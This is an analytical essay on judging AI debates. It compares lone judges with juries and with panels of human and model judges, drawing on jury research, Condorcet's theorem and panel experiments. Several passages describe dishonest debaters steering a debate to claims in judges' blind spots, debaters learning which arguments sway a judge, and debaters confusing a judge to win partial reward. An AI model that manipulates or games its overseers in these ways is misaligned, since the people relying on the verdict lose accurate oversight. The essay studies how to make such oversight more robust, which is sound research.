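A single judge has nobody to point out a mistake or delay the verdict until the judge has answered an objection. The evidence-first judge in the holiday debate could misread a price while filling in a careful table of costs and never find out. On a jury, eleven other people have heard the same evidence and might notice the mistake. Their help is limited, though, because juries correct some kinds of mistake much better than others, and jurors who privately disagree with a verdict usually go along with it.

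Most of the evidence comes from comparing juries with court judges, who also decide alone. Court judges are only loosely comparable to judges of AI debates, because they have legal training and years of experience that a debate judge may lack.

### Memory and mistakes of fact

Twelve people should remember more of a trial than one person. Ellsworth tested her mock jurors on the facts of Frank Johnson's case after they had deliberated for an hour. On average, they answered 8.8 of 14 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. They also did better than people who had watched the film but hadn't deliberated. On 18 true-or-false questions about the law, they averaged 11.7, which was not significantly better than guessing.

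Jurors corrected factual errors during discussion because someone usually remembered the right answer and insisted on it. They were much less willing to insist on the law, even when they had it right, and corrected only 12% of the wrong or unclear statements about it. Discussion made things worse on two juries, where jurors who had voted to acquit Johnson switched to manslaughter because others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter. The court judge had told them that involuntary manslaughter was not relevant to the case.

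When nobody was sure of the law, jurors tended to believe whoever sounded confident. They chose forepersons in much the same way. Most juries picked someone who claimed experience, but forepersons were only slightly more likely than other jurors to have served on a jury before (39% compared with 36%). Ellsworth left one jury out of her results because an amateur actor who had recently starred in *12 Angry Men* dominated it with arguments from the play.

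The judge of an AI debate can reread the transcript, and so relies less on other people's memories. But rereading helps only a judge who suspects a mistake. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, judges who reached the wrong verdict had often missed a clear argument from the honest debater. A second reader might have noticed some of those arguments.

Ellsworth's results suggest that adding judges wouldn't reliably correct a misunderstanding of the question. In an AI debate, though, one of the debaters usually stands to lose from the misunderstanding and so has a reason to point it out. The judge could restate the question in their own words before the first speech and let both debaters object.

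### Other readings of the same evidence

Jurors who have settled on one story struggle to imagine another. Deliberation seldom changes their minds at once, but it shows them that other people understood the same facts differently. Ellsworth points out that a court judge doesn't get this "vivid reminder".

Suppose Alice mentions that Alaska stays light until nearly midnight in June. One juror thinks of the extra hours for hiking, while another, who sleeps badly, thinks of lying awake. A lone judge will probably have only one of these reactions, and may not notice that it was a reaction.

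In Ellsworth's juries, jurors who favoured a murder verdict tended to bring up the earlier quarrel between Johnson and Caldwell, while those who favoured manslaughter or acquittal tended to bring up the punch Caldwell threw just before the stabbing. Each juror was selective, but together they covered both events. This only works if the jurors disagree, and juries sometimes skipped an issue when hardly anyone favoured the verdict it supported.

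Varied backgrounds plausibly make such disagreements more likely, but neither Ellsworth's experiment nor the survey by Waters and Hans shows how much variety helps. Ellsworth's participants were 93% white and came mostly from the prosperous suburbs around Stanford University. Waters and Hans found that age, sex, race and education generally didn't predict which jurors would disagree with their jury's verdict. The one exception was that Hispanic jurors who wanted to acquit were more likely than white ones to hold out. Panelists chosen to differ in these traits might therefore still judge a debate in much the same way.

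A judge of an AI debate at least hears two rival readings from the debaters. But each debater offers the reading most likely to win, and there may be a third that neither offers. In the Johnson case, the third was that Johnson wrongly believed the razor was out. A judge who only asks which debater's account is better could miss such a reading.

### Choosing who judges

Before a trial, lawyers question possible jurors and can have some removed, which excludes some people with an obvious bias. If another biased person is still selected, the jury has eleven other members. A single judge's bias affects every verdict that judge gives.

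Jury selection can also remove the most capable people. Courts excuse many of the better-educated jurors, and Ellsworth notes that lawyers may challenge anyone who knows something about the subject of the trial. Some critics conclude that the average jury is less competent than twelve people chosen at random.

Debaters would have a similar incentive if they could reject judges, because a debater defending the wrong answer would want to avoid a careful judge. Researchers would do better to choose judges by testing them on debates with known answers. They can test more thoroughly than a court can, especially when the judges are models, which can judge thousands of practice debates. But testing won't remove a bias that all the candidates share, because every judge they could choose would have it.

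### A minority that can block the verdict

When a verdict must be unanimous, a single juror can block it, so the majority has a reason to answer that juror's objection. According to Bornstein and Greene's 2011 article *Jury Decision Making*, juries that must be unanimous tend to deliberate more thoroughly. The majority doesn't always persuade the others, and about 6% of criminal juries in American state courts end without a verdict.

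Waters and Hans tried to find out how often jurors use this power. They asked the jurors in their survey what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". About one in ten, or 351 jurors, would have decided differently from their jury. (The article's abstract says that over a third of *jurors* disagreed, but its results show that 38% of *juries* had at least one juror who did.) Most of them went along with the majority anyway:

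| Juror's private verdict | Disagreed with the jury | Went along | Held out, and the jury hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | 167 | 108 | 59 (35%) |
| Guilty | 184 | 161 | 23 (12.5%) |

Jurors who disagreed with the majority were usually alone or had one ally. Having more allies seems to have made it easier to hold out, since half of the hung juries had a minority of three or more.

A unanimous verdict shows that no juror was willing to block it, but some jurors may still disagree with it. For example, 269 jurors gave in and still said afterwards that they would have decided the other way. That is hard to reconcile with research cited in *Jury Decision Making* suggesting that jurors in the minority give in only once careful deliberation has convinced them.

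However, not all of these jurors were suppressing a firm belief. They had been less certain than other jurors when they first voted and had found it harder to make up their minds. An unsure juror can reasonably defer to eleven people who have heard the same evidence. These jurors also tended to rate the legally correct outcome as less fair than other jurors did, so some may have accepted that the law required a verdict they disliked. The question was also ambiguous, and Waters and Hans acknowledge that some jurors may have answered with the opinion they held before deliberating.

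The jurors who disagreed with the verdict were more likely to have served on juries that voted early. They were also more likely to have voted by secret ballot. Among those who disagreed, 47% of those who went along and 53% of those who held out reported a secret ballot, compared with 37% of jurors who agreed with the verdict. Juries may vote early or secretly because they can already tell that the case is contentious, so these figures don't show that such votes leave disagreements unresolved.

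A single judge has no dissenting minority, only private doubts, which the judge can dismiss without answering them and without anyone else knowing they existed.

### How often do court judges and juries agree?

If these differences had a large effect, juries should often reach different verdicts from court judges who sat through the same trials. Kalven and Zeisel tested this in the 1950s by asking 555 court judges how they would have decided 3,576 trials that were in fact decided by juries. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. If we count half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals, the results are very similar:

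| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the court judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |

Court judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. Agreement ranged across courts from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

When the court judge and jury disagreed, the court judge was usually harsher. Eisenberg and colleagues think the main reason is that juries want stronger evidence before they convict. Among trials in which the jurors rated the evidence as middling, only the court judge would have convicted in 37, and only the jury convicted in 10. The complexity of the evidence explained little of the disagreement. Kalven and Zeisel also argued that when the evidence is close, jurors feel free to act on values that the law doesn't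 recognise. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, describe this explanation as "liberation".

In AI debates, differences in how much proof judges require matter mainly when they have to accept or reject a single solution. Two judges could then agree on how likely the solution is to be right and still give different verdicts, because one requires more proof than the other.

The figures also show what happens to hard cases when one person decides. In 28 of the later trials, the jury hung. The court judges would have convicted in 22 of these and acquitted in the other six, so in every one a lone decision-maker would have produced a verdict where twelve people couldn't. (Court judges who couldn't decide may have left the question blank, as happened in 79 other trials.)

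### Why agreement is not accuracy

Much of the 75% to 80% agreement between court judges and juries would occur by chance. Both convict in most trials, so they would agree about 62% of the time even if their verdicts were independent of the evidence and of each other. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) used the actual rate of agreement to estimate how often juries are right.

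Suppose that court judges and juries are equally accurate, each reaching the correct verdict with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Without the hung juries, they agreed in 77% of the later trials, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives a *p* of about 87%, which would mean that juries get roughly one verdict in eight wrong. (The equation also has a solution at 13%, in case both are nearly always wrong.)

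True accuracy is probably lower than 87%, because court judges and juries hear the same witnesses and can be misled by the same lie. If, for example, misleading evidence fooled both in 10% of trials, they would agree in all of those and would have to agree in about 74% of the rest to reach 77% overall. Their accuracy would then be about 85% in the other trials, but only 76% across all trials. The more mistakes they share, the less we can infer from their agreement. But if court judges were less accurate than juries, juries could be doing better than 87%.

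Spencer also used court judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence to estimate how often each makes each kind of mistake:

| Estimated rate | Court judge | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 87–88% | 83–85% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 37–39% | 20–25% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 2–3% | 13–14% |

On these estimates, court judges are right slightly more often than juries, mainly because most defendants are guilty and court judges rarely acquit a guilty one, though juries are less likely to convict an innocent one. The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance, and Spencer doesn't treat the estimates as conclusive. The estimates depend on a statistical model of the correct verdicts, which nobody observed, and the model was fitted to 271 trials that weren't a representative sample.

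The same caution applies to AI debates about questions with no known answers. Two judges who read the same transcript and agree may have believed the same false claim.

### What a court judge has instead

Few defenders of juries think the average juror is as competent as the average court judge. A court judge knows the law, which is where Ellsworth's juries were weakest, and has seen many trials to compare with the current one. Court judges can also explain their verdicts in writing, and a higher court can check the explanation. A jury usually announces only a verdict, so if it misunderstood the law, there may be no record of the mistake.

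Experience may improve court judges' accuracy less than we would hope, because they seldom find out whether a verdict was correct. Debate judges can get better feedback. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, which researchers can do whenever they choose the questions.

Training doesn't remove ordinary biases either. *Jury Decision Making* reports that court judges are susceptible to the same sorts of bias as jurors, citing work by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) on whether court judges can disregard inadmissible information. Jurors have trouble with this too, but the court judge can often exclude the information before they hear it. A court judge who sits alone has to look at it to exclude it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI advice in criminal courts, also allows for irrelevant influences such as fatigue and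 a defendant's demeanour, but it assumes these in a model and doesn't measure them.

Most judges of AI debates, like a court judge sitting alone, have to read a misleading claim before they can decide to ignore it. A separate check could act as a filter, as the software in Khan and colleagues' experiment did by marking which quotations were real.

### What could a lone judge be given?

A lone judge could be allowed to abstain, which would be the equivalent of a hung jury. If the judge abstained, the researchers could ask for another round, pass the question to someone else or leave the debate out of training. A judge who reports a credence of 50% is already doing something similar.

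Letting a judge abstain creates a bad incentive in training, because a debater who expects to lose would rather have no verdict. If an abstention gives each debater half the reward, a debater with a 20% chance of winning gains by confusing the judge. Abstaining also depends on the judge noticing a reason for doubt. A lone judge who is certain will give a verdict, but one doubtful juror can hang a jury even if the other eleven are certain. Even the most confident judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were sometimes wrong, and few of them would have abstained.

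A single judge could also be required, before giving a verdict, to write the most plausible explanation of the evidence that would make the other answer right, and then say what rules it out. This partly substitutes for a juror who disagrees, and it is more specific than telling the judge to keep an open mind. But a judge who doesn't believe the explanation may write a weak one that is easy to dismiss, whereas a juror who believes it will defend it.

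The losing debater could supply some of that resistance. The judge would write a draft verdict with reasons, let the losing debater reply once, and then decide. This would also catch some plain misreadings, since the debater has a strong incentive to look for them. But the judge might become attached to the draft, and a debater who reads many drafts in training could learn which arguments work on that judge. None of the debate experiments described so far tested this, so it is unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the risks.

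Written reasons are the easiest thing to add, particularly when the judge is a model. They let someone check a sample of verdicts against the transcripts without judging every debate again. They are less useful as evidence of how the judge decided, because people and models can justify a verdict they reached in some other way.

None of these measures gives a lone judge new knowledge or a colleague who can refuse to agree. Researchers could ask a model to write the opinions of twelve imaginary jurors, which might turn up a reading it would otherwise have missed. But none of those jurors could supply a fact that the model lacks, such as that Alaska's hotels close for the winter.

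## Can a panel of judges supply what one judge lacks?

A panel is several judges who reach one verdict on the same debate by voting or discussion. It can correct a member's mistake only if the others don't make the same one. Model judges usually share their mistakes, so panels of models have mostly done little better than one good judge. There is less evidence about panels of people. Small groups that voted after reading a debate did well, but hardly better than their members did on average.

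### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several judges choose between two answers, and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one judge being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Then the majority of an odd-numbered panel is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

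For example, suppose three judges are choosing between Alaska and Bali, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 78%

The same calculation gives 87% for a panel of seven.

The theorem also implies that larger panels do worse when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of seven 29%. This could easily happen in an AI debate, because a skilled debater or a common misconception can push most judges towards the wrong answer.

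Another difficulty is that judges may differ in accuracy. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to ask the best judge alone, if we know who that is.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Condorcet's least realistic assumption is that judges make mistakes independently. All the judges of a debate read the same transcript, so if Bob makes up a price for food in Bali and Alice has no chance to reply, all seven may believe him. Judges that are copies of one model also share any gaps and habits from its training.

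Error correlation, written r, measures how far judges are wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. If each judge is right with probability p, the share of K judges who are right varies from one debate to the next with this variance:

p(1 − p) / K × [1 + (K − 1)r]

For independent judges, the part in square brackets is 1. Correlation makes it larger, so in terms of variance, K judges are worth only this many independent ones:

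K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Seven judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 7/4, or 1.75, independent judges. A panel with this correlation is never worth more than two independent judges, however large it is.

To work out how often the majority is right, we also need to know how the mistakes cluster. A common model, the beta-binomial, lets debates vary in difficulty, so that nearly every judge is right about some and nearly every judge is wrong about others. For judges who are right 70% of the time, it gives these results:

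| Judges | Majority right if independent | Majority right if r = 0.5 | Worth in independent judges if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| 3 | 78% | 71% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 84% | 72% | 1.67 |
| 7 | 87% | 72% | 1.75 |

Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. When seven judges all choose Bali, they are right 99.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but only about 83% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlated judges are also unanimous in about half of all debates, compared with 8% for independent judges, so a researcher who trusted unanimous panels would often be overconfident.

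### Do model judges make different mistakes?

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested panels of models that picked the better of two answers without reading a debate. They built some panels by running one model several times with some randomness and taking the majority vote. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five.

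These three figures are weaker evidence against panels than they look. The judge was right less than half the time, so a panel of independent copies should have done worse, at about 44% with three judges and 43% with five. The rise to 48.2% amounts to only eight pairs.

Yang and colleagues measured error correlations on the same pairs of 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated runs of the Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for another family, MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, five judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones, and at 0.7 they are equivalent to 1.3. Predictions of a panel's accuracy were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one when they allowed for correlation. Some of this improvement was automatic, since the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes.

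Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than independent judges would have. Using a better judge helped far more than adding copies of a weak one. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. However, debate is meant for questions where no stronger judge is available, so a panel may be the only option left.

*SLMJury* reports a similar result for better judges. Its judges, who could see a reference answer, had to decide whether a solution was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried all ten panels of three drawn from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 points, which is smaller than the margin of error. The worst was right 88.82% of the time. If the three members of the best panel had made independent mistakes, their majority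 would have been right about 97% of the time.

Grading with an answer key is a different task from judging a debate, and judges may make different mistakes in each. For instance, strong judges might all make mistakes on the same ambiguous solutions but disagree about which debater to believe. Neither of these studies can rule that out.

### A panel that read debates

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, did give their panels debates to read. In their system, models argue for each of two answers to a user's request. Five model jurors then read the transcript, score both answers and vote without talking to each other. GPT-4-Turbo plays every part. In some runs, each juror also has a persona, such as a retired professor of ethics or a technology entrepreneur. The system agreed with people's preferences this often:

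| Jurors | No personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Five | 81.3% | 85.1% |

This is the best result for any of these panels. Five independent jurors who were each right 72.5% of the time would have reached 87%, so the panel without personas achieved about three-fifths of that gain. This is surprising for five copies of one model, given how closely copies agreed in the audit by Yang and colleagues.

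Part of the gain from 72.5% with one juror to 81.3% with a panel may have come from the debate. A single GPT-4-Turbo judge that read no debate also scored 72.5%. Either reading the debate did not improve a single juror's score, or the score reported for one juror was measured without a debate. In the second case, the gain combines the effect of reading a debate with the effect of having a panel.

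The score also measures agreement with human preferences rather than whether the judge found the truth. Personas raised it from 75.2% to 80.9% on subjective tasks such as writing and role-play, but only from 80.1% to 80.6% on coding, mathematics and factual questions. That is roughly what we would expect, since imaginary jurors have no information beyond what is already in the model. (Both scores with personas are below the overall 85.1%, so these two categories may not cover all the questions.)

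### People who voted after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people in their experiment on little-known technologies. After reading the debate, some participants discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Others discussed it with two models, each arguing for one of the statements. To test voting, the researchers grouped answers that people had already given alone and worked out what each group would have decided, rather than running separate sessions.

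| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The rows for voting count groups, and the rows for discussion count individual people. Only the two voting gains are statistically significant.

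The groups' votes were nearly 20 points more accurate after the debate than before it, but most of that rise came from reading the debate rather than from voting. The published percentages imply that individual voters were right about 47% of the time beforehand and 61% afterwards. After the debate, a majority vote was only a point or two more accurate than the average person.

Condorcet's theorem explains why the rise is larger for groups than for individuals. Voting amplifies the members' tendency, so it lowered accuracy when most members were wrong and raised it slightly when most were right. For independent groups of three, the theorem predicts a rise from 46% to 66%, close to the observed change. A majority vote therefore helps only if the debate has first brought the typical judge's accuracy above 50%.

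### Should confident judges count for more?

A confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to judges who are more confident. This makes sense if the judges are independent and well calibrated. Suppose two answers, Bali and Alaska, are equally likely at first. One judge is 90% sure of Bali, which is odds of 9 to 1. Five others are each 60% sure of Alaska, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Together, the five give odds of about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵) for Alaska, so the one confident judge should narrowly outweigh them.

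In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence made the majority vote only 2.8 points more accurate. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would make this a difference of two groups, and the weighted vote had the same lead before the debate. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

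Confidence isn't always a good guide to accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' study of rhetoric, a vote weighted by confidence would have given the most influence to people who were usually wrong. Models are a particular worry because, as Prasad and Nguyen found, arguing can by itself make them more confident. A judge that always reports 95% confidence would dominate a weighted panel even if it were no more accurate than the others.

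Setting the weights from each judge's past record on debates with known answers would be safer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests giving less weight to badly calibrated people. It leaves open whether confidence-weighted pooling is useful for training AI systems.

### Did discussion help?

In a discussion, judges could point out each other's mistakes, which they can't do by voting. But discussion made no measurable difference in the human groups, where accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a net loss of one correct answer among 127 people. Adding two models to the discussion gave a small gain that could easily be chance. Each model was also assigned a side, so the models acted more like extra debaters than fellow judges.

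A few minutes of conversation is a weak test, and other research is more encouraging. UK AISI cites a 2018 paper by Navajas and others as evidence that discussion can have an outsized effect on a crowd's accuracy. The paper's title indicates that this result came from combining the conclusions of several small debates. Researchers could do the same by having several panels discuss an AI debate separately and then vote, so that a mistake in one panel doesn't spread to the others.

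For models, discussion was sometimes harmful. Carro and colleagues formed most of their model panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told each copy to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Panels of three split two to one, and panels of seven split four to three. The true belief had the majority in half of the panels and the false one in the other half, so the design itself kept overall accuracy near 50%. The panels of three finished with these results:

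| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted vote | 55.3% |
| Majority vote | 53.8% |
| Discussion, free to disagree | 50.0% |
| Discussion, had to agree | 44.0% |

Panels that had to agree did significantly worse than all the others. Before the discussion, their majorities had been right 49.0% of the time. Most of the loss came from panels whose majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judging from these figures, panels with a false majority hardly improved, going from about 5% to about 6%. A lone judge with the false belief seems to have persuaded the others more often than a lone judge with the true one.

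Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about larger panels in general, because the added judges had assigned beliefs in almost the same proportions as the original three.

### Did the minority give in?

Judges in the minority after the debate were much more likely than those in the majority to change their answers during discussion. When the panel of three did not have to agree, 25.1% of minority judges switched, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When it had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

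Carro and colleagues call this conformity, meaning that a judge adopts the majority's view because it is the majority's view. The first pair of figures doesn't establish that by itself. A judge with two opponents hears more arguments against its answer than a judge with one opponent and one ally, so it has more reason to switch even if it ignores how many judges disagree. The second pair is stronger evidence, because minority judges switched twice as often when the only difference was an instruction to agree.

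Judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right, which is when giving in does harm. In panels of three copies, they abandoned a true belief 25.8% of the time and a false one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or Claude may have followed an instruction to hold a false belief more firmly. When the comparison accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference could have been due to chance.

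Panels that mixed five different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, the minority gave up a true belief 11.1% of the time and a false one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, but the drop wasn't significant. With three judges, the advantage of mixed panels was smaller and not significant.

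Discussion clearly helped only in the panels that mixed different models, and the reason is unclear. Those panels also had personas with different backgrounds, so either the models or the personas could explain the improvement. Some of the other models had also been quicker than Claude to drop a false belief when they judged alone, and discussion may simply have given them another chance to do so. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, so we don't know whether a vote would have worked as well with less effort.

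Two other experiments suggest that a good judge gains little from talking to other judges. Yang and colleagues paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal, and weak judges improved a great deal when they had a strong partner. But Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together were right 89.7% of the time, while GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time. The gains are also unreliable, because the software counted unreadable opening replies as votes for the first answer and kept no record of how often this happened. In *SLMJury*, three judges criticised each other's verdicts, and no panel did better after discussion than its strongest member. The best panels fell short by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

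### Private votes before discussion

A panel should vote privately before its members talk, because a single copied vote can remove the benefit of having a panel. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, so their majority is right 78% of the time. If they instead vote aloud and the second judge copies the first, those two votes always form a majority, and the panel is right only as often as the first judge, which is 70% of the time.

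Jurors who vote aloud sometimes seem to copy earlier voters, which private voting prevents. Privacy is easier for a debate panel than for a jury, because researchers can combine the judges' verdicts without the judges ever meeting, while a jury has to deliver one verdict that its members will stand behind.

Carro and colleagues found that panels of models did better when the judges voted privately than when they had to agree, which fits this advice. But they never tested the effect of seeing other judges' votes on its own, so the advice to keep votes private is an inference from the losses under forced agreement and from the mathematics.

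If the judges discuss the debate, they could exchange reasons before they see the count and then vote privately again. The researchers could then use debates with known answers to check which of the two votes is more accurate. They should also let the panel finish divided, because a vote of four to three shows that the debate was close, and forced agreement would hide this.

Private voting removes only the mistakes that judges pick up from each other. Seven judges voting separately can all accept the same made-up price, and seven copies of one model mostly will. Adding more judges also won't correct a shared bias towards whichever answer comes first, but swapping the order of the answers will.

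### Would a diverse panel stop debaters exploiting the judge?

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weakness of debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

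Suppose each judge has blind spots covering 10% of the claims that could come up in a debate. A dishonest debater facing one judge needs to steer the debate to a single claim in that 10%. Against a panel of seven, the debater needs a claim that fools at least four judges. If their blind spots are independent, only about 0.27% of claims would fool that many.

This is a large improvement, but how much protection it gives depends on how many claims the debater can reach:

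| Claims within reach | Chance that one fools a single judge | Chance that one fools a panel of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 24% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 93% |

Even if a panel is right about nearly every claim, a debater who is good at finding the exceptions can still fool it. If all seven judges have the same blind spots, the panel is no harder to fool than one judge.

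The experiments support the warning about shared errors better than they support the proposed remedy, diversity. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and the others predict that majority voting will preserve an error that most of the panel shares. That happened in the panels of copies, but the result was almost guaranteed because the researchers had given the majority its false belief. The main evidence for diversity comes from discussion in mixed panels of seven, and the doubts already mentioned about what made those panels different apply to it.

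Other results suggest that diverse judges are hard to find. The mixed panels in the audit by Yang and colleagues still made correlated errors, and the best panel in *SLMJury* gained almost nothing from combining two families of models. Even people may share some of the models' weaknesses, since the rhetoric in Liu and colleagues' study worked on both. It might be better to measure which judges fail on different debates and build panels from those. *SLMJury* notes that this requires knowing each judge's errors case by case, which is impossible when the questions have no known answers. Researchers could estimate those errors from practice debates, but debaters in training would look for claims unlike the practice ones.

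None of these experiments trained debaters against a panel. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so their results show how well panels judge ordinary debates, but not how well they judge debaters who are searching for the panel's weakest point. To test the argument directly, researchers could train one set of debaters against a mixed panel and another against a panel of the same size made up of copies of the mixed panel's best judge. They could then compare how long each panel's verdicts stay reliable.
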